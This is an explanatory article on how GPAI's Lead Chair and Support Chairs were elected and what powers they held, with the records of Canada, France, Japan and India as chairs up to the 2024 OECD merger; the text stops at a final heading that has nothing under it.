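# The Rotating Chairs of the Global Partnership on AI

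## How the three chairs were chosen and what each could do

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The idea came out of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Canada and France developed it during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, and formally proposed it at the Biarritz summit in August 2019 (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development [OECD], 2020). Until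 2024 three members shared the leadership of GPAI's Council: the current chair, the next chair and the previous year's chair.

Every member sat on the Council, which held final authority. Ministers normally met once a year as the Ministerial Council, and officials met at least three times a year as the Executive Council. Experts did the project work, serving as individuals and not as delegates of a country. They formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group and divided into working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A Steering Committee with seats for governments and experts connected the Council and the experts. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries, hosted the Secretariat that served the Council and the Steering Committee, while centres in Montréal and Paris served the experts. GPAI drew its shared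 values from the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but the two organisations were distinct, and every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer saying so.

### Election and voting

The rules for the three chairs are in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revised text that the Council approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Membership under these terms carried no legally binding rights or obligations, so a chair could not legally compel the other members and had only the procedural powers they had agreed to give it.

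Paragraph 28 puts three members at the head of the Council "in staggered one-year terms": a Lead Chair for the current year, an Incoming Support Chair and an Outgoing Support Chair. The Council elects only the Incoming Support Chair, by simple majority in an annual vote run by the Secretariat. The winner becomes Lead Chair the following year and Outgoing Support Chair the year after that, so a single election commits a country to three years of work. The rules only imply this succession, but France held the three seats in that order between 2021 and 2023.

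Most other Council proposals pass unless a member objects, in which case they go to a vote and need a two-thirds majority. The Council can also decide in writing. Members then have two weeks to object, though the Lead Chair can shorten this period for good reason after consulting the Support Chairs.

The two thresholds are slightly odd in that electing a future leader of GPAI took fewer votes than a contested decision on the next year's themes. Counted against the full 2023 membership of 29, the election would have needed 15 votes and the decision 20, though the real numbers could have been lower because the rules have no provision on abstentions. The rules also have no procedure for an election in which no candidate wins a majority. Members seem to have dealt with that by ranking the candidates, since the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat referred to "first-preference votes" in its report on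 the 2022 election, which India won.

### The powers of each seat

The Lead Chair had the most to do. Under paragraph 29 of the GPAI rules, it chaired the Council's meetings, hosted and organised the annual summit and ministers' meeting "unless otherwise agreed", and took a leading part in speaking publicly for the members. It spoke under the guidance of the Executive Council, so it could not simply announce its own positions in GPAI's name. It also co-chaired the Steering Committee with the person the experts elected to chair their group.

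The Lead Chair also has some smaller powers. It decides whether the ministers meet in person or online. It can call extra meetings of the Executive Council and, as chair of the Council, defines how confidential those meetings are. The Secretariat must consult it regularly between meetings. The text does not give it a casting vote, a veto over Council decisions or a budget.

The Incoming Support Chair's main power was to propose the agenda. Each year the experts suggested themes for the following year. The Incoming Support Chair drafted a proposal based on these suggestions and GPAI's wider work, and consulted the other two chairs about it. The Executive Council discussed the draft and sent a final version to the ministers for approval. After the ministers approved the themes, the working groups proposed projects, the Steering Committee assembled these into a Work Plan, and the Executive Council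 approved the plan. The country holding the chair could thus put its own idea in the draft, but it needed the other members' support at two later stages and experts willing to turn the theme into projects.

The incoming chair drafts the themes because they are for the following year, when that country will be Lead Chair. If the sitting Lead Chair drafted them, each country would spend its year in charge carrying out its predecessor's programme.

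The rules give the Outgoing Support Chair very few powers. It supports the Lead Chair, has a right to be consulted on the themes and on shortened deadlines, and keeps a seat on the Steering Committee. Its influence must have depended mostly on how much effort its officials were still willing to put in.

All three chairs sat on the Steering Committee, which under the 2022 rules has twelve seats, six for governments and six for experts. The chairs take three of the government seats, and the Executive Council fills the other three, one of which it reserves for an emerging or developing country. When someone objects to a proposal, the committee decides by a two-thirds vote. With every seat filled and everyone voting, it takes eight votes to pass a proposal and five to block it, so the three chairs could not pass or block a proposal on their own. Under the rules, government participants are also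 supposed to gather and represent the views of all members, not only their own.

Paragraph 7 also limits GPAI's subject matter. It focuses GPAI on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and rules out work on national defence. A Lead Chair that wanted GPAI to negotiate new international rules for AI would first have needed two-thirds of the ministers to agree to change the Terms of Reference.

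The rules allow the Ministerial Council to issue public statements "when appropriate", but do not assign anyone to draft them. The Secretariat prepares documents for ministers' meetings and the Lead Chair speaks for the members, and either role could plausibly extend to writing a declaration. In October 2023 Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who was then co-chairing the Steering Committee, spoke at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), Iida presented the first ministers' declaration, adopted in Tokyo in 2022, as one of Japan's own initiatives as Lead Chair, meant to carry GPAI's message to the rest of the world. His remarks suggest that the chair initiated the declaration, but they do not establish who drafted it or how much other governments changed it.

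### What the 2022 revision changed

The three-seat pattern predates the 2022 text. After the Council met in December 2020, the French AI news site ActuIA reported that France had become incoming vice-president, with Canada presiding. The 2022 revision had more effect on the bodies the chairs led than on this pattern.

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), updated a year before the Tokyo meeting, describes a stronger Steering Committee. It had eleven seats, five for governments and six for others. It drew up work plans, established working groups, and assessed countries' applications to join before the Council decided on them. It also selected self-nominated experts, subject to the Council's approval. A profile in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* also lists guiding the Secretariat among the committee's tasks.

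The 2022 rules moved most of this to the Executive Council. The council now assesses applicants, and the Steering Committee is only invited to give its views. The council also establishes the working groups, appoints the experts and directs the Secretariat, though the committee still makes proposals on the groups and recommendations on the experts. The committee gained a sixth government seat, reserved for an emerging or developing country.

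The revision weakened the chairs in one way and strengthened them in another. They had held three of the five government seats on the Steering Committee, and afterwards they held three of six. ETV Bharat described the earlier arrangement for 2022–2023, when the two runners-up in the chair election took the other two seats. But decisions also moved from the Steering Committee, which the Lead Chair ran jointly with the experts' chair, to the Executive Council, which the Lead Chair chaired alone. The change in the balance between governments and experts was probably more important. Experts had a majority of the seats on the Steering Committee and have none on the Executive Council.

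### Who held the seats, and when a term began

The table gives the three seats for each year and the summit the Lead Chair hosted at the start of its term. The years are the ones in ministers' declarations, except for 2021, which stands for the term Canada's government called 2020–2021.

| Year | Lead Chair | Incoming Support Chair | Outgoing Support Chair | Summit host, place and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
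| 2021 | Canada | France | None (Canada was the first chair) | Canada: Montréal, held online, 3–4 December 2020 |
| 2022 | France | Japan | Canada | France: Paris, 11–12 November 2021 |
| 2023 | Japan | India | France | Japan: Tokyo, 21–22 November 2022 |
| 2024 | India | Serbia (elected for 2024–25) | Japan (by the order of succession) | India: New Delhi, 12–14 December 2023, and again 3–4 July 2024 |
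| 2025 | Serbia, as co-chair | None | None | Serbia: Belgrade, 3–4 December 2024 |

The last row shows a different system because GPAI joined with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024, and co-chairs replaced the three seats. GPAI (2024) records that Serbia and the Slovak Republic led the Belgrade summit together. The term "co-chair" is ambiguous, because Alan Paic, who headed the Secretariat, had already used it loosely in 2023 for the Lead Chair and the two Support Chairs.

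Every summit in the table except India's second, in July 2024, took place in the calendar year before the one it is listed under, because GPAI's members counted terms in two ways.

Some sources counted a chair's term from one summit to the next. Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020) treated the Montréal meeting of December 2020 as the start of Canada's 2020–2021 term. Eleven months later, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021), the Canadian minister "formally passed the torch" to France in Paris, and France became chair for 2021–2022. Iida described the same practice in the session that Digital Watch transcribed, saying that a Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its tenure and that Japan took over from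 France on that day in Tokyo.

The ministers' declarations date the chairs' terms by calendar year. In Tokyo, the ministers thanked France as "2022 Lead Chair" and named Japan as Incoming Support Chair, with Japan to be Lead Chair in 2023 (GPAI, 2022). GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, is clearer still. In it, they commended the efforts of "India, the Incoming Support Chair", which was hosting the summit, and looked ahead to India as Lead Chair for 2024. By Iida's account, India was already Lead Chair that day, about two and a half weeks earlier than the declaration implies.

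The Terms of Reference set no date on which a term begins. They refer to a "current year" Lead Chair, which suggests a calendar year, but they also make the Lead Chair host of the summit. If terms ran from January to December, France should have hosted the November 2022 summit, unless the members had agreed otherwise. If the chair changed hands at the summit, Japan was the right host. ETV Bharat called the takeover planned for Tokyo "symbolic", which would fit a ceremonial handover before a legal start in January, but that reading is hard to reconcile with Iida's statement that Japan succeeded France on that very day. It seems more likely that nobody needed an exact date, since the declarations were written to thank one country for the year just ending and wish the next one well.

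GPAI never merged its two ways of dating the chairs' terms. In July 2024 ministers welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair "for 2024-25" (GPAI, 2024), and that December they called Serbia the 2025 co-chair (GPAI, 2024). The difference matters when comparing the chairs, because a summit presented the results of the previous Lead Chair's year but was organized by that chair's successor.

### Why stagger the terms

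GPAI's Terms of Reference give no reason for staggering the terms, so what follows is inference from how the rules work.

The most concrete reason is the summit calendar. A country that must host ministers and experts from all the members on the first day of its term has to start preparing earlier. Election a year ahead gives it time to find a venue and money, and the support seat lets its officials watch a full cycle of meetings before they have to run one. The arrangement also helps themes continue from one term to the next. Since the Incoming Support Chair has to consult both the other chairs, a new leader would find it awkward to drop everything its predecessors had begun, and the rules let ministers continue existing themes as well as approve new ones. Only one of the three countries changes each year, so the other two already know the work.

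Members choose the lead country a year before it takes over, and in that year its government can fall or lose interest. One year in the lead is also short for projects that may run longer. Other parts of GPAI also provided continuity, perhaps more than the chairs did. Under its rules, experts serve for three years and may serve again, their chair can be re-elected twice, and the Executive Council agrees the Secretariat's budget and programme for three years at a time.

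## Canada and France, 2020 to 2022

Canada became the first Lead Chair at the Montréal summit in December 2020. France took the incoming seat, and the outgoing seat stayed empty because no country had chaired GPAI before. All three seats were first filled in November 2021, when France became Lead Chair in Paris and Canada moved to the outgoing seat.

### Elected or agreed

It is unclear whether the members ever voted for either country. When the founders launched GPAI in June 2020, they had already chosen Canada to host the first experts' plenary, according to the launch text in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. In *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, delivered at the Montréal summit, Macron (2020) thanked Italy, Japan and the United States as the newly elected members of the Steering Committee. He said they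 would work alongside France and Canada, which he did not describe as elected.

In his speech of 3 December, Macron already spoke of preparing France's presidency of the Council. The Council first met the next day, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*, which reprints a statement by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. So France's succession was not decided by a vote at a Council meeting. Members could have voted in writing beforehand, and must have chosen Italy, Japan and the United States in some such way. ActuIA makes this slightly less clear by describing all five governments as newly elected to the committee, though it calls France the "designated" next chair.

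More likely, Canada and France agreed the order between themselves and the other founders accepted it. The two countries had designed GPAI together, and each hosted one of the two centres that supported the experts. The OECD hosted the Secretariat under a joint agreement with Canada and France (OECD, 2024).

The first Steering Committee therefore had five governments: Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. On the experts' side, ActuIA lists Joanna Shields as chair of the experts' group, Ashley Llorens for science, Francesca Rossi for industry, Carly Kind for civil society and Christina Colclough for labour. The sixth seat went to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

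The empty outgoing seat seems to have left room for one more elected government. By 2022 the five governments were Japan, the United States, Canada, France and Brazil, according to *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a Japanese-language briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Three of them were the chairs, and Italy no longer had a seat.

### Canada's year

The Montréal centre organised the summit, which was held online because of the pandemic. More than 200 experts and 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries took part, according to the Canadian release, reprinted by Canadian Manufacturing. At least five of the fourteen founding countries therefore sent nobody of ministerial rank. Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, was the first Council Chair. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined, and UNESCO became an observer.

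Ministers also gave the working groups their "first operational guidelines", according to the Italian minister's *Minister Pisano participated in the first international meeting of GPAI* (2020), which does not spell them out. At the meeting, Paola Pisano, Italy's Minister for Technological Innovation and Digitization, argued for sharing data between countries, especially on health and logistics.

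The experts had already been working for months when Canada's term as chair began at the Montréal summit, so their earlier work cannot be attributed to that term. In May 2020 the G7's science ministers agreed that GPAI's initial focus should include the response to COVID-19, and the launch text assigned that work to the experts in June. A separate pandemic group started the same year. Five groups reported on their progress at Montréal, and the group on responsible AI had already produced a catalogue of existing initiatives. Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021), by a Japanese government advisory panel, describes the catalogue as sorting these initiatives under ethics, governance and social good, with about 30 marked as promising. The panel's own draft guidelines for AI research were among them.

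Canada's most visible act as chair was the Council meeting of 30 June 2021. François-Philippe Champagne had by then succeeded Bains as minister. The main account is the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021), whose dateline gives the year as 2020, evidently a misprint, since the meeting was about priorities for "the remainder of 2021". Canada put forward three subjects:

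- climate change
- health and life sciences
- the effect of AI on human rights, including gender equality

The experts then presented the projects planned for that year, on COVID-19, inclusive economic growth and working conditions. Some used data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, and others used AI to search for new drugs.

The timing makes it hard to credit Canada with the year's projects. Under the 2022 rules, a Lead Chair inherits themes that ministers approved before its year began. Canada had no predecessor, and it announced its priorities halfway through the year, when the experts already had projects for that year. Canada was also not alone in promoting these subjects, since Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO had urged the Council in December 2020 to take up climate change and gender.

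Canada's priorities lasted, however. *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the same three as GPAI's existing themes in November 2022, when Japan added a fourth. France seems to have kept Canada's list unchanged for its whole year as chair. Setting the themes that two successors worked under is probably the most Canada achieved through the chair itself.

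The responsible AI group wrote a draft roadmap for using AI against climate change, which was presented at COP26, the United Nations climate conference, in November 2021. The Government of Canada cited this as a sign of GPAI's momentum. In September 2019, before GPAI existed, Canada had also promised up to 10 million Canadian dollars over five years to the Montréal centre, which later supported the group. It would presumably have paid this money regardless of who held the chair.

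Membership grew from 15 at the launch to 19 after Montréal. By January 2022 it had reached 25, according to *Holding GPAI Symposium* (2022), a notice from Japan's communications ministry. The six newest members were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden. France had held the chair for only two months by then, so most of the work of admitting them probably took place during Canada's term.

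### The Paris summit

France hosted the second summit on 11 and 12 November 2021. Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, organised it and also ran GPAI's Paris centre. Representatives of 18 member countries and the European Union attended.

Much of the programme reviewed Canada's year. The working groups were to present reports on ten topics from the 2021 work plan, according to Inria Chile's *GPAI 2021* (2021). France, the host, added sessions on Earth observation, Latin America, regulation and the United Nations' development goals. Inria's Chilean branch ran the Latin American session, with speakers from Chile as well as from Brazil and Mexico, the region's only GPAI members. The regulation session had officials from the European Commission, the White House and the British and Singaporean data protection authorities on one panel, about seven months after the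 Commission proposed its AI law.

Accounts differ slightly on when the first handover took place. According to the Canadian release, Champagne, joined by Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, passed the chair to France during the opening ceremony. The programme published by ActuIA (2021) lists a "Pass the Torch Celebration" at 5:15 that afternoon. Perhaps Champagne announced the change in the morning and the organisers marked it again in the evening. In either case, O became Lead Chair that day, and GPAI's *Cédric O* lists him as Council Chair for 2021–2022.

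In his remarks as departing chair, Champagne urged the other members to use the experts' proposals and recommendations. His concern was reasonable, because members had no obligation to act on anything the experts wrote.

France does not appear to have published a list of aims for its year. The closest thing is Macron's speech in Montréal, eleven months earlier. He argued that innovation and trust were inseparable, and named mass surveillance, discrimination, cybercrime and disinformation as harms already holding progress back. He said dealing with them would take commitments, changes in behaviour and "sometimes regulation too". Macron explained why France wanted GPAI to exist but set out no projects or deadlines, so the speech is little help in judging France's year. The extra sessions in Paris are better evidence of France's priorities, though they took up only a few hours on the first two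 days of its term.

### No declaration, and a decision on Japan

Ministers adopted no declaration at either summit. Both Japanese ministries describe the declaration adopted in Tokyo in November 2022 as the first at a GPAI summit, and the Italian and Canadian releases about the earlier meetings do not mention one. The founders issued a joint statement in June 2020, before the Council existed.

The evidence on the two founders is uneven. Ministers briefly assessed France's year in the Tokyo declaration. There is no equivalent for Canada's year, and the record depends heavily on press releases from the Canadian government, which had an interest in describing its own work favorably.

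Japan was chosen at the Paris meeting to follow France as chair. METI's briefing dates the decision to the ministerial Council of November 2021. Two later documents are consistent with this. The Tokyo declaration names Japan as Incoming Support Chair during France's year, and METI's *GPAI Summit 2022 to be Held in Japan* (2022) announced, a month before the Tokyo summit, that Japan would chair for a year from November.

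How the members chose Japan is much less clear. The briefing says only that the Council decided it, and gives no vote count or other candidates. Japan had sat on the Steering Committee from the start and may have been the obvious choice. First-preference votes were reported for India's election a year later but not for the 2021 decision, so it is not possible to say whether Japan faced a contest.

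### France's year

In Tokyo, the ministers thanked France for progress under its leadership, "such as work on data trusts, pandemic response and climate change", and for efforts to strengthen GPAI as a body of governments and outside experts (GPAI). They also named Japan and Canada, the two Support Chairs, in the same sentence.

All three lines of work had started before France took over. The pandemic work dated from 2020, data trusts were among the experts' projects at the June 2021 Council meeting, and the climate roadmap existed in draft by the time Champagne handed over the chair. All three also came from the part of GPAI that the Montréal centre supported. According to the GPAI FAQ of November 2021, that centre supported work on responsible AI, the pandemic subgroup and data governance, where data trusts would naturally fit. The Paris centre supported work on the future of work, and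 on innovation and commercialisation, and the ministers singled out nothing from either. Their thanks to France are therefore weak evidence of what France did, and read more like a courteous list of what GPAI had been working on.

METI describes three strands of work in 2022 by the innovation group, whose experts worked with the Paris centre: small and medium-sized firms' use of AI, intellectual property, and small agricultural businesses. The intellectual property strand published preliminary findings on model contracts for AI. France was connected to this work through Inria, which would have supported the Paris centre's expert groups whichever country held the chair.

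Experts stayed on from one year to the next, which also explains a good deal of the output. Nicolas Miailhe, who spoke in the responsible AI session in Paris, organised a session in Tokyo a year later on using AI for the climate. Michael O'Sullivan represented the pandemic group in Paris and organised a session in Tokyo on using privacy-protecting technology to prepare for pandemics. Laurence Liew and Françoise Soulié, of the innovation group, spoke in Paris and organised a demonstration in Tokyo of an online portal for small firms. The experts volunteered perhaps six to eight hours a month, and a change of chair made little difference to their work.

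France also seems to have convened ministers less often than Canada. GPAI counted the Tokyo meeting as the Council's fourth session. The first three were presumably those of December 2020, June 2021, halfway through Canada's term, and November 2021, so France apparently held none between the Paris and Tokyo summits. French officials may well have met their counterparts in other settings during the year.

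Of the ministers' thanks, the part about strengthening GPAI fits France best. Members must have negotiated the revised Terms of Reference largely during France's year, since they approved them on the second day of the Tokyo summit. The ministers said the revision was meant to improve dialogue between governments and experts and open the way to shared funding for projects. Leading the Council through such a negotiation is the Lead Chair's job, and the expert groups could not have done it. Still, there is no published account of who drafted the new rules or how hard France pushed for them.

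GPAI had 25 members in both January and June 2022, then admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye at the Tokyo meeting. Japan held the chair when the Council approved them, but applications went through the Steering Committee first, so much of the preparation probably took place while France was chair.

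## Japan and India, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022, GPAI's members voted to choose Japan's successor as Lead Chair. India won more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, or at least 17 if all 25 members voted. According to ETV Bharat, Canada and the United States came next and took the other two government seats on the Steering Committee, alongside Japan, France and India.

Much of the Indian coverage presented India's chairmanship as an immediate takeover from France. According to Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For* (2022), India's electronics ministry announced on 20 November that India would take the chair "for 2022-23" in Tokyo the next day. Entrepreneur India's *India To Take Over the Chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial* (2022) quotes a tweet by Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible, saying that India "assumes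 Chairmanship" on 21 November. PSU Watch's *India takes over Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI* then reported that the takeover had happened. ETV Bharat linked the takeover to 1 December, when India was to begin its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but the same article listed Japan as Lead Council Chair.

The reports were wrong because the members had elected India as Incoming Support Chair. In Tokyo, France passed the lead to Japan, and India took the incoming seat that Japan was leaving. Chandrasekhar addressed the opening session by video as the minister of the next chair country, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The mistake seems to have started with the Indian ministry, which treated winning the election as taking office in its statement. The Indian government's Digital India website correctly lists India as Incoming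 Chair in 2023 and Lead Chair in 2024.

### The Tokyo and New Delhi declarations

The Tokyo summit was GPAI's first in Asia. About 300 people attended in person and roughly as many online. Ayano Kunimitsu, a Japanese parliamentary vice-minister, chaired the ministers' meeting on 22 November, which approved the 2023 work plan and budget and adopted GPAI's first ministers' declaration. The ministry's slides attribute the declaration to Japan's initiative as chair. Yoichi Iida said the same a year later, but he worked for the same ministry, so the two accounts are not independent.

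India hosted the next summit in New Delhi on 12–14 December 2023, where ministers adopted their second declaration on 13 December. The table compares the two declarations' passages on the chairs and their priorities.

| Subject | Tokyo, November 2022 | New Delhi, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks to the three chairs | France, Japan and Canada, for progress on data trusts, pandemic response and climate change, and for strengthening GPAI | Japan, India and France, for strengthening GPAI; no specific projects |
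| Separate thanks to the Incoming Support Chair | None | India, along with the Secretariat, the expert centres and the Executive Council, for bringing members and experts closer together |
| Aims of the next Lead Chair | Japan: a resilient society and the empowerment of citizens | India: fairer access to computing, data and other resources for AI research |
| New priority | None in the text, though the Council approved one at the same meeting | Sustainable agriculture |
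| Election of the next chair | Welcome for India | None |

The ministers thanked Japan less fully than they had thanked France. In New Delhi they did not mention a resilient society, which they had backed as Japan's aim a year earlier. The difference is not strong evidence that Japan achieved less, because most of the work for which they had thanked France began before France's term. But the omission means the New Delhi text cannot be used to judge Japan's theme.

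Ministers used the same cautious wording for both incoming leaders. They "support the intention of Japan" in GPAI's Tokyo declaration and "support the intention of India" in its New Delhi declaration. Both times, they endorsed an aim without promising computers, data or money for it.

India got its own wording, or something very close to it, into the declaration. At the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, the Indian official Kavita Bhatia said India wanted fairer access to computing, data, software, testbeds and "other AI relevant resources", according to the rough live captions published by IGF (2023). The ministers adopted almost the same list two months later. They added that any sharing must comply with intellectual property and data protection law, which Bhatia had not mentioned. Another government may have asked for this condition, but no drafts are public.

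The parallel for Japan is weaker. A month before the Tokyo summit, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022) that it would use GPAI to promote democratic values and human-centric AI. The Tokyo declaration has a clause on "human-centred values and democracy". But human-centred values were already part of the OECD principles that every member had accepted, so Japan may have had little persuading to do.

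### What became of "resilient society"

At the Tokyo meeting, ministers added Japan's theme, using AI for a resilient society, to the three priorities that Canada had put forward in 2021. Japan had drafted its proposal as Incoming Support Chair. A year later, the theme had the most projects of the four. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists nine projects under it, seven under human rights, and two each under climate change and health. Five of the nine were new and four continued from the 2023 plan.

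The experts described the theme as covering disaster response, resource allocation and infrastructure planning, yet none of the nine titles is about disasters or infrastructure. Three of the continuing projects, on small firms, farming and intellectual property, carried on work that the innovation group was already doing before Japan took the chair. The experts seem to have filed existing work under the new heading. One farming project is also listed under climate change.

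The most prominent new project was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), which brought all the working groups together. Its origins had little to do with Japan's theme. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days after the Tokyo summit opened. According to the report, officials from the United States, which held no chair's seat, then asked Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts' group, for a quick analysis of generative AI. She and her colleagues organised an online town hall for governments and experts in May 2023, which led to SAFE, the largest change in the experts' plans that year.

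Japan had more influence through the G7, which it also chaired in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on advanced AI. They asked GPAI to support it with practical projects. Martinez wrote that the experts had 18 projects under way or planned that addressed the G7's ten areas of concern, though some of the projects predated the request. Iida told the forum in October that Japan wanted closer links between the two bodies.

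He also said that Japan had proposed a third expert centre, in Tokyo, to the Executive Council that year. The members agreed in December 2023, according to the *Activity Report* (2025) of CEIMIA, the Montréal centre. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese public research institute, was to host the centre and support work on generative AI. NICT's *Participation in the OECD Global Strategic Group* (2024) reports that the centre's staff presented SAFE in Paris in October 2024.

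The Tokyo centre is probably the most lasting result of Japan's term, and it outlived the three-chair system. Holding the chair must have helped Japan propose the centre to the other members. But governments fund their own expert centres, so Japan's willingness to pay was at least as important as its position as chair.

### India's two themes

Bhatia told the forum that before India took the lead, it had held meetings for three of the four expert working groups, where Indian companies and researchers met GPAI's experts, and that a fourth would follow. The ministers mentioned such meetings when they thanked India in New Delhi.

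They also mentioned the first Innovation Workshop, held in Montréal in September 2023, where officials and experts designed projects together. India can take only part of the credit, because CEIMIA had proposed the workshop in earlier years and organised it with the Paris centre. The organisers planned three tracks but cancelled the one on climate change because too few people were interested, even though climate change had been a GPAI priority since 2021.

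India's own programme had two parts. The first, which it called "collaborative AI", was for countries to share the computing power, data and tools that AI research needs. Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat, supported this at the forum. He argued that a few large private companies did much of the research while governments spread their smaller budgets over many separate national efforts, and that governments could pool those budgets through GPAI.

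Experts at the May town hall had already made a similar recommendation, to give scientists better access to resources, and one track of the Montréal workshop discussed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. This was the process the rules set out, in which experts made suggestions and the incoming chair chose among them.

Turning the theme into a project was harder. The experts' 2024 plan includes a proposal called Coordinating Compute Access, which closely fits India's aim. It was one of five proposals from the workshop that needed money beyond the basic project budget, which Canada and France provided. The experts invited any member to adopt it, but there is no sign that India, which seems the obvious candidate, did so. In March 2024 India's government approved $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that includes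 computing capacity.

India held a session on collaborative AI in New Delhi in July 2024, with speakers from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and the OECD. Mathieu Marcotte, a director at CEIMIA, complained that agreed solutions often went unimplemented because of a lack of political will and too little support for developing countries. In the summit report (GPAI, 2024), the organisers listed the session among the results because it brought people together to look for ways to narrow the gap between countries, but they did not list any shared computers or data.

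Sustainable agriculture, the other part of India's programme, gained more formal recognition as a priority. The *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, describes both subjects as new thematic areas that India had proposed and GPAI had accepted. In the declaration, however, the ministers called only agriculture a "new thematic priority".

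Martinez said at the summit that India's presidency had put agriculture at the top of what members wanted from AI, according to IndiaAI's *India presidency puts agriculture on top for ai led transformation* (2023). She was not a neutral observer, since she led the experts' farming project. That continuing project was the only one on agriculture in the 2024 plan. The experts had finished their report on the plan in November, a month before ministers approved the new priority, so India began its year as Lead Chair with no new farming project to promote.

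Instead, the ministry held a domestic meeting in March 2024 and an international one online on 3 April, which had 95 participants from 24 countries. They discussed crop yields, farmers' access to markets and credit, and farming in a changing climate. In one example from Colombia, advice based on satellite images had reportedly cut fertiliser use by 30%. India wanted to collect such cases in a shared repository of AI tools for farming, which would also have served its first theme. The ministry's report gives the numbers of participants and breakout rooms under "Outcomes" but does not list a new GPAI project.

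The chair therefore had the most influence over the wording ministers adopted and the meetings it could host. Projects depended more on what the experts were already doing and on who would fund them. India also had less time than its predecessors to change this, because members spent the first half of 2024 deciding whether GPAI would continue in its existing form.

### The end of the hosting agreement

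The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's Secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated a replacement during 2023, Japan's year in the lead, but failed to agree on one, according to a concept note that the Secretariat wrote for them in June 2024 (GPAI, 2024). They supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a long-term arrangement. The note does not explain why the talks failed.

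At the New Delhi summit, the Executive Council and the ministers "welcomed the Chair's proposal" for a small working group on GPAI's future. The Secretariat did not say which country was Chair. It was Japan if terms ran by calendar year, or India if the chair changed hands at the summit.

"The Chair" more likely means India. The summit agenda published by GPAI (2023) puts the Executive Council's meeting on the evening of 12 December, after the opening ceremony. If Iida was right about the handover, India had taken over by then. The Tokyo summit also offers a precedent, since Kunimitsu chaired the ministers' meeting for Japan even though the declaration adopted there called France the 2022 Lead Chair. If India presided in New Delhi in the same way, "the Chair" would naturally mean India. Japan could still have prepared the proposal beforehand, and only the minutes could settle the question.

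Eighteen members joined the group at first, nearly two-thirds of the 29. It met five times between January and May 2024 and offered the Executive Council two options:

- keep GPAI's governing structure but move the Secretariat out of the OECD
- create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name

The Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March. It attached conditions, among them that GPAI should keep its identity and brand, include a wide range of countries and preserve the experts' role.

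The note gives no reasons for rejecting independence, but some likely reasons are easy to guess. Members would have had under four months to find the Secretariat a new home and funding. The United States, a powerful supporter of the OECD link, had favoured hosting GPAI there from the start, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI*. The merger was also cheaper. Countries outside the OECD would pay an initial €20,000 a year, compared with an existing contribution of €54,000 for the Secretariat, while OECD countries would pay through the OECD's regular budget.

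The decision to merge GPAI with a larger organisation, to which India did not belong, fitted awkwardly with India's plans. Bhatia had told the forum that India wanted GPAI to become for AI what the World Health Organization is for health. The ministers had promised in New Delhi to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" three months before their officials chose the merger.

India could still secure equal treatment. The concept note gives OECD and non-OECD members the same part in discussions and decisions, and would let the Secretariat recruit citizens of any member country. After the Executive Council approved an earlier draft on 4 June, the Secretariat clarified the passages on equal footing and control of the budget at the request of one member it did not name. That member may have been India, but Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were also outside the OECD and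 had the same interest.

The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment in writing, after which the text would count as approved. The comment period was usually two weeks, so India presumably used its power as Lead Chair to shorten it because the hosting agreement was due to expire on 30 June. If so, this is one of the few visible cases of a Lead Chair using a procedural power on an important matter.

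### The July 2024 meeting

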